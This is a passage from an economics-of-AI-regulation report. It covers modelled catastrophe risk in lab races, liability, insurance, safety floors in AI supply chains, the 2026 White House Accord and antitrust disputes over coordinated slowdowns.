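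These percentages follow from inputs that Gan assumed, so they are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The model therefore assumes that safety research works and can't be used as evidence that it does. If the risk begins at 25%, the same plan lowers it to 14%, again cutting the cumulative danger by about half. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. In one variant where the danger continues, a constant-share plan leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

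The 63.5% threshold is almost as fragile. It rises to 240% if customers' satisfaction levels off faster as they receive more computing power, in which case capability research should supply the computing power whatever happens to the chips. It falls to 43% if satisfaction levels off more slowly. If capability research starts with more than 64% of the computing power, it is always the better source. Anthropic's registration statement implies that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes from this that capability research should supply the computing power. However, the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

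### Setting a price or setting a quantity

In Gan's model, the regulator dictates how a lab divides its chips, but a real government has to choose a legal instrument. That choice affects who decides how much to spend on safety.

| Instrument | Example for AI | Who decides how much safety to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Every major model must undergo ten weeks of testing | The regulator |
| Quantity cap | Developers may use only so much computing power for training | The regulator, though firms might trade their allowances |
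| Tax | Developers pay for each week of testing they skip | The developer, given the price |
| Liability | Developers pay for harm after it happens | The developer, given its own view of the risk |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers must hold cover for that harm | The developer and its insurer |

Martin Weitzman, whose work on climate catastrophes came up earlier, compared prices with quantities in 1974. A regulator has to set either one before it knows what safety will cost, and Weitzman's rule gives the advantage of a price over a quantity as

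*Δ = σ²·(c − b) / (2c²)*.

Here *c* is how steeply the cost of each additional unit rises, *b* is how steeply its benefit falls, and *σ²* is the variance of the part of the cost that only firms know. A price is better when *Δ* is positive, and a quantity is better when *Δ* is negative.

Suppose week *q* of testing costs a developer $2*q* million, plus or minus $6 million depending on facts the regulator can't see. The regulator expects the tenth week to be the last one worth having, because it would cost $20 million and bring $20 million in benefits. It can require ten weeks or charge $20 million for every week short of 20. Under the charge, a developer with low costs tests for 13 weeks and one with high costs tests for seven.

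| Average loss compared with the ideal | Benefit falls by $1 million a week | Benefit falls by $6 million a week |
|---|---|---|
| Require ten weeks | $6 million | $2.25 million |
| Charge for skipped weeks | $1.5 million | $20.25 million |
| Advantage of the charge | $4.5 million | −$18 million |

When the benefit of each extra week of testing falls slowly, it makes sense to let developers with high costs test less. When it falls steeply, a shorter test leaves out weeks that were worth far more than they cost, which favors a standard or a cap. The benefit probably falls steeply for a model near some dangerous threshold, where slightly too little testing could be disastrous. It might fall slowly for everyday errors in a customer service chatbot. Any figure for how fast the benefit falls or the cost rises in AI safety would be a guess, though, so the rule is more useful for structuring the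 argument than for settling it.

Taxes have another difficulty when the harm varies from one use to another. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the right tax on a sector, as a share of its output from the new technology, is

*μ·λ·η·(H − F) / (ρ − g)*,

where *H* is the damage to society after a disaster and *F* is the part that firms bear, both as multiples of that output, *ρ* is the discount rate and *g* is the technology's growth rate. With the numbers from their slower-growth illustration, and with *H* at 4 and *F* at 2, the tax is 71% of output. It has to be different in every sector, so the government needs detailed knowledge of damage that hasn't happened yet.

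A uniform tax delays adoption of a risky technology but doesn't change the order in which firms adopt it. Firms that bear little of the damage still adopt it earliest, even if they do the most harm to others. AI-made disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox" that bars the most harmful sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others free to use it. They prove that some version of this is always better than no regulation when firms bear only part of the damage. Combining it with a uniform tax is generally better than using either alone.

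### Bans, taxes and the next version

A technology that does net harm today may be worth having after more research. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing designs of a technology, either of which may prove harmful. In this model, liability does at least as well as a tax, a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on research ranks last.

Suppose each round of research adds $10 billion to the value of a design, and each version does $15 billion of harm. The first version then causes society a net loss of $5 billion, and the second a net gain of $5 billion. A research ban prevents the second version but lets firms keep using the first. A ban on use stops the loss but removes any reason to work on a better version. A tax equal to the harm stops firms from using the first version and still rewards whoever develops the second. Liability has a further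 advantage because the government in this model taxes only proven harm, while firms that expect lawsuits also consider the harm that the rival design might do.

The ranking applies to moderate harm. If the harm were $25 billion, the second version would still leave society $5 billion worse off, and the case for a ban would be much stronger. Because of this limit, which Gans acknowledges, the result gives little guidance on catastrophes.

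### When developers don't believe in the risk

Taxes and liability both rely on developers to respond sensibly to a price, and their response depends on what they believe about the risk. For example, a product might earn its developer $400 million. The regulator thinks it has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, which makes the expected harm $1 billion, but the developer thinks the chance is 1%. If the developer has to pay only when harm happens, it expects to pay $100 million and releases the product.

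The regulator could multiply the charge by ten to offset the first developer's optimism. But a second developer that shares the regulator's view would then expect to pay $10 billion, and would withhold a product worth $5 billion to society. To set the right charge for each developer, the regulator would have to know what each believes, and a developer has a strong incentive not to reveal this.

A $1 billion charge on release, fixed in advance, avoids part of the problem because the developer pays the same amount whatever its beliefs. Those beliefs matter again when the developer chooses between releasing now and running a trial, because later charges would depend on the trial's results and an optimistic developer expects good ones. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that taxes on either expected or actual harm generally fail to produce the right amount of testing and release when developers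 hold different, hidden beliefs.

The proposed alternative is approval in two stages. The regulator first allows a release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it either allows a wider release or withdraws the product. This works even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe, because developers no longer decide whether to release. Financial regulators have run similar trials since 2015, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority started one, and more than 50 have adopted the approach.

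The weak point of two-stage approval is its reliance on the regulator's judgment. The model measures success by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so developers' optimism counts as an error by definition. A developer that has studied its system for a year may know more about the risk than the regulator, and two-stage approval would ignore that knowledge. The approach is most convincing when the trial would settle the disagreement about risk.

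### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

A simpler flaw of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $20 billion of assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $200 billion, and could halve that chance by spending $50 million a year. This would save society an average of $100 million a year, but it would save the developer only $10 million, because bankruptcy caps its loss at $20 billion. The developer therefore doesn't spend the money. It would make the same choice even if courts worked perfectly and it agreed with everyone else about the risk.

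Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes one effect in the other direction. If an accident bankrupts a company, the money it spent on safety would have gone to the victims anyway, so safety effectively costs the company less. This effect is small when an accident is very unlikely, as in the example.

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) found, in an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, that compulsory trials combined with liability could produce the best outcome even when developers can't pay in full, provided testing is cheap. Compulsory insurance deals with the shortfall more directly. If the developer in the example has to insure the whole $200 billion, a fair premium is $200 million a year. The safety measures would cut that to $100 million, so they would pay for themselves. The law has to require the insurance because a company gains nothing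 by insuring against claims it would never have to pay.

The calculation works only if the insurer can see what the developer does and set the premium accordingly. If the premium is $200 million however careful the developer is, the developer saves nothing by being careful. It will then be less careful than it was without insurance, when it stood to lose its own $20 billion. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it with inspections, deductibles and conditions on cover, and insurance reduces harm only when these measures prevent more carelessness than the cover encourages.

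Trout argues that insurance is most likely to improve safety where accidents are rare, very large and hurt outsiders. Customers can punish a company for a faulty product by going elsewhere, so an insurer has less to improve. Insurers can also pay for safety research that no single company would fund. American car insurers, for example, jointly finance an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout also cites evidence from environmental law, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling, that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. None of this helps against people who cause harm on purpose.

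Insurers' record is mixed, however. Some have charged too little to win customers, and some have encouraged paperwork that protects against lawsuits more than accidents. Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophes, from one specialized insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers. A developer couldn't meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary, because the risk would stay within the company. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not pay for the research. Guerreiro and colleagues report that some large insurers are trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies. This kind of cover therefore probably won't appear without a law.

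This insurance would be hard to price. If six developers each had a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the insurer would see a claim about once every 167 years. It would have to base premiums on inspections and expert judgment, much as a regulator bases its decisions, but unlike a regulator it would lose its own money if it was wrong. A $200 billion policy would also pay only 2% of the $10 trillion cost of the catastrophe in the previous section, which killed one million people. Any incentive to be careful about the other 98% would have to come from rules that apply before a release.

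## How AI developers respond to safety rules

Developers decide how much safety work to do partly based on what they expect other companies to do, and a safety rule changes those expectations. Most of the figures so far leave out this effect and count only the safety a rule adds to what developers already do. If a law makes one company add ten units of safety work and its supplier then cuts twelve, the product becomes less safe even though both companies obey the law. Companies in the same supply chain can leave safety work to each other in this way, and rivals can respond to a safer technology by developing it faster.

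### Leaving safety to the next company

For many AI products, a frontier developer trains a general-purpose model and another company, the downstream developer, adapts it, for example into an assistant that answers patients' questions. Either developer can make the product safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when the law sets a minimum level of safety for one or both developers.

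In the simplest version, the general-purpose developer moves first and brings the model to a safety level *s₀*. The downstream developer then raises it to *s₁*. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue *r*, because customers pay more for a safer product. The general-purpose developer keeps a share *δ* of that revenue and the downstream developer gets the rest. Costs rise with the square of the safety each one adds, so the general-purpose developer's profit is

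*δ·r·s₁ − c₀·s₀²*

and the downstream developer's profit is

*(1 − δ)·r·s₁ − c₁·(s₁ − s₀)²*.

The solution starts with whoever moves last. The downstream developer adds safety until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens once it has added

*(1 − δ)·r / (2c₁)*.

This amount does not depend on *s₀*, so each unit the general-purpose developer adds raises final safety by a full unit. By the same reasoning, the general-purpose developer adds *δ·r / (2c₀)*.

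Suppose *r* is 1, the two companies split revenue equally, and both cost coefficients are 1/4. Each company then adds one unit, and final safety is 2. Each earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 1² = 0.75.

Now the law requires the downstream developer to sell a product with safety of at least 1.6. The product already exceeds that level, but the general-purpose developer now knows that safety will reach 1.6 even if it invests nothing. It would then earn 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.80, more than the 0.75 it earned before, so it stops investing. The downstream developer must provide all the safety itself, at a cost of 0.64, which leaves it a profit of 0.16. It complies because this is still better than leaving the market, and final safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

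The table shows this case and several others with the same revenue and costs.

| Floor on general-purpose developer | Floor on downstream developer | Final safety | General-purpose developer's profit | Downstream developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 1.4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.23 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
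| 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A safety floor of 1 on the general-purpose developer stops it from cutting back and restores final safety to 2, which is only the level the companies would have reached with no law.

Raising the minimum safety standards for both the general-purpose developer and the downstream developer increases safety and both companies' profits. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue that work brings in, so both do less than would be best for them jointly. They can't fix this with a promise, because once the general-purpose developer has done its part, the downstream developer earns more by doing less than it promised. A law makes the promise credible, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why some companies ask for regulation.

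### When backfiring occurs

Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on the downstream developer alone will backfire whenever the two companies share revenue and have costs of this form. The floor has to be below the level of safety the companies would reach without it, but close enough to make cutting back attractive. In the example, floors between 1.5 and 2 backfire. The range is wider when the general-purpose developer keeps more of the revenue. It starts at 1.8 if that developer keeps 20%, and at about 1.2 if it keeps 80%.

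A safety floor of 2 or more can't lower safety, but it can be unfair. A floor of 2.5 leaves the downstream developer with no profit and raises the general-purpose developer's profit by almost two-thirds. A floor on the general-purpose developer alone also can't lower safety unless it drives a company out of the market, because the downstream developer adds the same amount of safety regardless. The EU's rules currently resemble this arrangement, since its duties on general-purpose models are in force and those on high-risk systems are postponed, though few of its duties set a level of safety.

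The example also assumes that the law covers every product built on the model, but most laws on uses of AI cover only some. If the covered products bring in a share *f* of the revenue and the downstream developers are otherwise alike, a floor backfires only when it lies between 2 − *f*/2 and 2. If the law covers 10% of the revenue, only floors between 1.95 and 2 backfire, and the general-purpose developer cuts its investment only from 1 to 0.9, because it still wants to sell safe models to everyone else. The European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk, so backfiring would probably be a minor problem for a rule limited to those systems, but it could be serious under a broad rule. If a floor of 1.6 covers 90% of the revenue, the general-purpose developer cuts its investment to 0.1, and the safety of products outside the law falls from 2 to 1.1.

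The economic model treats safety as a single number, so safety work by the downstream developer can fully replace work by its supplier. That might be roughly right for the accuracy of medical answers, but it is wrong for an AI model's ability to help someone design a pathogen, which a company building a medical assistant can do little about. The economic model also has only one general-purpose developer. In a real market, a downstream developer whose profit had fallen from 0.75 to 0.16 would look for a supplier that did its share of the safety work. Finally, the economic model leaves out harm to outsiders, so it can't be used to judge whether a safety level of 2 was high enough to begin with.

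A safety floor imposed only on downstream developers can still lower safety when the model includes a second attribute, performance. In one simulation with three downstream developers, such a floor lowered safety for two of them. But Laufer and colleagues present no case of a real developer cutting its safety work in response to such a floor. The result is a good reason to check what suppliers will do before regulating only their customers, but it is weak evidence about how often the problem arises.

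### Racing for leadership

Frontier developers also respond to each other. Li Gan's model in the previous section followed a single lab through an 18-month takeoff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs in the same takeoff, each choosing how much of its computing power to use for research on more capable models. Safety research is fixed at 5% of computing power, and the rest is used to serve customers.

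Whichever lab leads at the end is likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys all of them. A lab therefore tries to maximize

*e^(−H) · e^(−r·T) · (p·Π + B)*.

Here *H* is the total danger over the takeoff, averaged across the labs, so *e^(−H)* is the chance that everyone survives. *T* is the date the lab finishes, *r* is its monthly discount rate, *p* is its chance of winning the prize *Π*, and *B* is what its business is worth without the prize. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies the lab's odds of beating that rival by *e^κ*. With Gan's value for *κ*, 0.075, a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

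The speed of the race follows from what one month is worth to a lab:

1. Finishing a month sooner is worth 0.25% of the lab's value because the payoff comes earlier.
2. It is worth another 2.5% because the lab is more likely to win the prize. The formula for this part is *κ(N − 1)π/N*, where *N* is the number of labs and *π*, set at one half, is the prize's share of the industry's total value.
3. The extra danger threatens all three labs, and each counts only a third of it. A lab will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay lowers *H* by at least 3 × 2.75%, or 8.25 percentage points.
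4. A common rule delays every lab equally, so nobody's chance of winning changes. The labs together should accept a month's delay if it lowers *H* by just 0.25 points.

The first threshold is 33 times the second, so racing labs turn down many delays that would benefit them as a group.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
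| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% are the same assumed inputs as in the single-lab model. Gan chose the strength of the contest that would make labs race at that speed, so the paper can't show that competition is why labs move fast. It does show that the contest would have to be strong, because the other two forces, impatience and the uncounted danger to rivals, would together justify a threshold of only 0.75 points.

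The 69-month figure should also be interpreted with caution. The rule that produces it nearly stops capability research and maximizes the value of the labs. It does not account for what customers lose by waiting, which would favor a faster pace, or for the lives of everyone outside the labs, which would favor a slower one. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

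Small delays reduce the risk only slightly. At racing speed, slowing all three labs enough to add one month would lower a 75% probability of catastrophe to about 73%, and a 25% probability to about 24%.

The model also bears on liability. Perfect liability would roughly require each lab to count all the danger its own research creates, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 33%. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the probability would fall to 12%. Liability could therefore reduce the risk substantially and still leave most of the contest in place. The two effects are closer in size when the danger is lower, and in the 25% case the uncounted danger explains slightly more of the gap than the contest does.

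### When labs spend the safety gain on speed

In the model, racing labs respond to better safety research by speeding up. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63% if the labs don't speed up. But they then increase the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 61%, which brings the probability back up to 66%. Across several such cases, the speedup cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement. A cost-benefit analysis that credited a safety rule with the full improvement would therefore overstate the rule's benefits.

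A rule that makes every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety lowers the probability to 54%. The labs put the other 75% into capability research and leave none for customers, which no company that has to pay for its chips would do. This happens because the model leaves revenue from customers during the takeoff out of a lab's payoff, so it probably exaggerates how hard labs would race. The same omission explains why a fourth lab pushes research to 95%.

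Still, the direction of that last result conflicts with a common view of competition. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser at the White House, said in March 2026 that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs". Rivalry among five labs should bring customers lower prices and better models. In Gan's model, adding labs also gives each one more rivals to beat and a smaller share of the danger to worry about. The result depends partly on an assumption that each added lab makes the others less dangerous, so that total danger at a given speed stays the same. Without that assumption, labs may slow down as their number grows, although total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

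Other models of the race produce some of the same results. Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors (2026) find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts it toward speed. This differs from adding a lab with its own chips. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance toward a safety threshold that keeps rising. The firms can race forever when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. Gan's labs race even at a 75% risk, perhaps because each has to choose one level of research and keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. If so, requiring developers to report what their models can do has a benefit that a count of paperwork hours leaves out.

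If one of the three labs slows down alone, cutting its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, because each is now more likely to win and gains less from an extra month's lead. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves, but the lab that slows down gives up almost any chance of leadership. Even a voluntary delay of one month lowers its odds against each rival by about 7%, whereas a law that delayed all three by a month would leave the odds unchanged. A developer might therefore sincerely support a compulsory one-month audit that it would never undertake alone, which matters for the baseline of the invented audit rule.

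Gan's most surprising result is that open source would slow labs to the pace of the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, each lab's research would advance all of them together, so none could get ahead. In practice, publication is late and incomplete, and it helps foreign rivals, so the result is more useful for understanding the race than as a policy.

### An experiment on falling behind

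These models assume that labs calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them to compete in a simple race for money, each playing a company developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of ending it, for an average of nine. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A winner or tied player then risked a setback that would wipe out all of these earnings. Its probability was the share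 of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no difference. A separate test of people's willingness to take risks also did not predict who would play unsafely.

The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Two players who always choose safely for nine rounds can expect 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize and runs only a 10% risk of a setback, even with the 90% maximum, so their expected payoff rises to 99 units. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% barely lowers the expected payoff from one unsafe choice, which was often enough to win.

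The rival's last move did predict unsafe play. Among players who were level and had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafely. The effect of position in the race was less clear. After a round in which both had played safely, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but that estimate was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just played unsafely against a safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead more likely to play unsafely again. The paper's title therefore overstates its results, which give stronger evidence that players copy a rival's behavior.

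Both findings came from exploratory analysis done after the registered predictions had failed. Each player's choices also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the game, so the researchers warn against reading the 1.9 as the effect of one unsafe move. The setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while the case for regulating AI rests mostly on harm to others. The experiment offers some support for the idea that unsafe conduct spreads between rivals, but its numbers don't apply to AI companies.

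### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies develop frontier models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and the sixth, Nvidia, makes AI chips. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks on companies that train and deploy frontier models:

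1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, although it says laws might make sense later. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

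The accord applies its checks to the companies that train the models, so it avoids the backfiring problem. It requires someone to check a company's controls but sets no minimum level of safety for the model (a "floor" in the supply-chain model).

The accord also leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because a month's lead is worth as much after the signing as before. In the model, audits can help only by increasing safety work or making it more productive, and labs would offset part of the gain by speeding up. Even if the accord led every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety, the probability of catastrophe would be 54%, compared with 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. Gan doesn't model the monitoring itself, which might catch problems that extra safety research would miss.

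Players in the experiment copied what they saw, and they were more likely to switch to safe play after a rival had played safely. What companies learn about each other may therefore affect how safely they act. Audit results could reassure companies that their rivals are being careful, but the accord doesn't require anyone to publish them. Publishing poor results could also do harm, since a company that learned its rivals were careless might become careless too.

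The signatories showed no sign of slowing down that day. Basu reports that OpenAI announced many new products, including a personal assistant, while its president was signing the accord.

### Competition law and agreements to slow down

If one lab's restraint achieves little and the law doesn't limit the pace of AI development, the labs could agree on a limit among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between rivals, without considering any justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

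Safety is an awkward defense under either approach, because the benefit of a slowdown is less danger, not more competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable.

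In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in an essay for companies to coordinate on a slower pace. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for a waiver.

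Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The complaint treats the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The companies can answer that executives who publicly agree about a danger haven't agreed to take any specific action. The subscribers would also have to show that the models they pay for became worse than they would otherwise have been.

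The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they accept that a company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

| How the labs slow down | Probability of catastrophe in Gan's model | Risk under the Sherman Act |
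|---|---|---|
| They don't | 75% | None |
| One lab slows down alone | 57% | Very low |
| All agree privately on the common pace | 6% if all keep to it | High |
| A law imposes the common pace | 6% | Very low |

Private agreement is also less reliable than it appears in the table, because each lab would gain by secretly speeding up again. To prevent that, the labs would have to monitor each other and punish cheating, both of which would make the agreement look more like a cartel to a court.

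Economists have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between labs to slow research, even when the danger is real. Suppose three labs each spend $10 billion a year on research to keep level with the others. If all three cut that to $5 billion, none loses customers to a rival, and together they save $15 billion. Customers get slower progress for the same subscription price. The labs would want this deal even if AI were safe, so their willingness to sign it is weak evidence of risk. Gan's common rule has the same weakness because it is defined as the pace that maximizes the labs' joint profit. Gan thinks the law should distinguish agreements about research speed and safety from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

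Officials have shown little sympathy for AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is far broader than a waiver for certain conversations. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

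Much safety cooperation may not need an antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already offers several routes, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Under one of these, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standard-setting. The Act could cover a shared method for testing whether a model helps people make weapons, but is much less likely to cover an agreement to release nothing for six months. The White House Accord falls between these two cases. A president's signature doesn't exempt anyone from the Sherman Act, and Gan notes that the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

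Legal doubt can also deter cooperation that a court would have allowed. An article in Lawfare makes this argument and cites a leading developer's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if its closest competitors verifiably did too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) sets out legislation and regulatory guidance that could reduce this doubt.

Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results and methods, which costs customers much less than a joint slowdown. Under the earlier assumptions about the audit rule, delaying twelve releases by a month costs $6 billion a year, whether a law or a private agreement causes the delay. Officials can compare that cost with the reduction in risk and change the length of a delay required by law, but the companies that profit from a privately agreed delay decide how long it lasts. An exemption would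 be easier to defend if a public body had to approve the length of each slowdown and the agreement expired unless that body renewed it.

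## Who bears the costs: small firms, customers, workers and households

The cost of an audit falls on customers through higher prices, workers through lower wages, or investors through lower profits. The share customers pay depends first on whether the cost grows with sales.

### When customers pay and when they don't

Suppose a law charges developers 40 cents for every $20 monthly subscription they sell. If the price rises by *Δp*, customers buy less, in proportion to the elasticity of demand *ε_D* (written here without its minus sign). Developers keep *t − Δp* less from each sale, where *t* is the charge, so they offer less, in proportion to the elasticity of supply *ε_S*. The market settles where the two reductions match:

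*ε_D·Δp = ε_S·(t − Δp)*.

Customers' share of the charge is therefore

*Δp / t = ε_S / (ε_S + ε_D)*.

With a supply elasticity of 3 and a demand elasticity of 1, customers bear 75% of a 40-cent cost. The price rises by 30 cents, and developers absorb the other 10. If the demand elasticity is 2 instead, customers' share falls to 60%. The side that can more easily go elsewhere pays less, regardless of which side the law requires to pay.

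The formula applies to a market with many sellers, none of which can set the price, but frontier developers can set theirs to some degree. A single seller facing a straight-line demand curve and a constant cost per customer would pass on only half of the charge.

The audit fee behaves differently because it is fixed for each release. If *c* is the cost of serving one more customer, *Q(p)* the number who buy at price *p*, and *F* the fee, the developer's profit is

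*(p − c)·Q(p) − F*.

The price that maximizes the developer's profit before the fee also maximizes its profit after the fee, whatever *F* is. The developer therefore has no reason to raise its price at first, and the fee comes out of its profit, which hurts most where sales are small.

Customers pay higher prices later if the audit fees drive a developer out of the market. In a standard model, each developer chooses how much to sell and the market then sets the price. In this invented example, nobody will pay more than $50 a month, an extra subscriber costs $10 a month to serve, and six identical developers have 100 million subscribers between them. With *n* developers, the price is (50 + 10*n*)/(*n* + 1) dollars, which is $15.71 with six and $16.67 with five. Losing one developer therefore costs customers about $1.1 billion a year, more than nine times the $120 million in fees for all twelve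 audits. Each of the five remaining developers pays $20 million in fees but earns about $410 million a year more than it did with six in the market.

A $10 million fee would drive out of the market only a developer that was already close to breaking even. But the example shows how a fixed fee can impose costs by reducing the number of firms rather than by raising prices in the short term.

### What Europe's data protection law did to small firms

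The best evidence on fixed compliance costs comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It requires firms to secure personal data, keep records of how they use it and delete it on request. Jiménez Hernández, an economist who has studied the regulation's costs, points out that it covers more than 20 million firms and has no minimum firm size.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and launches of new ones fell by 47%. In the paper's model, developers launch an app if its expected revenue exceeds the fixed cost of building it, and the GDPR lowered that revenue and raised that cost. Nobody can tell beforehand which apps will succeed, so the missing launches included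 future hits. The paper estimates that users would eventually lose 32% of their consumer surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

The study has no comparison group, because the GDPR applies to any app with European users. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (Kollnig and Binns, 2022) offers a better explanation for much of the drop in apps. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it was also removing apps that lacked a privacy policy. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in one day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, which looks like Google deleting apps rather than developers independently withdrawing them. Apple's store lost about 10% of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, but it had already lost 8% before then.

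Google may have tightened its privacy checks partly because of the GDPR, so the law may have contributed to the purge. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had left the business, but it suggests that the GDPR did lead developers to remove apps, though probably well under a third of the total. The result applies best to small companies that build cheap products on someone else's AI model, and hardly applies to a frontier model that costs $1 billion to develop.

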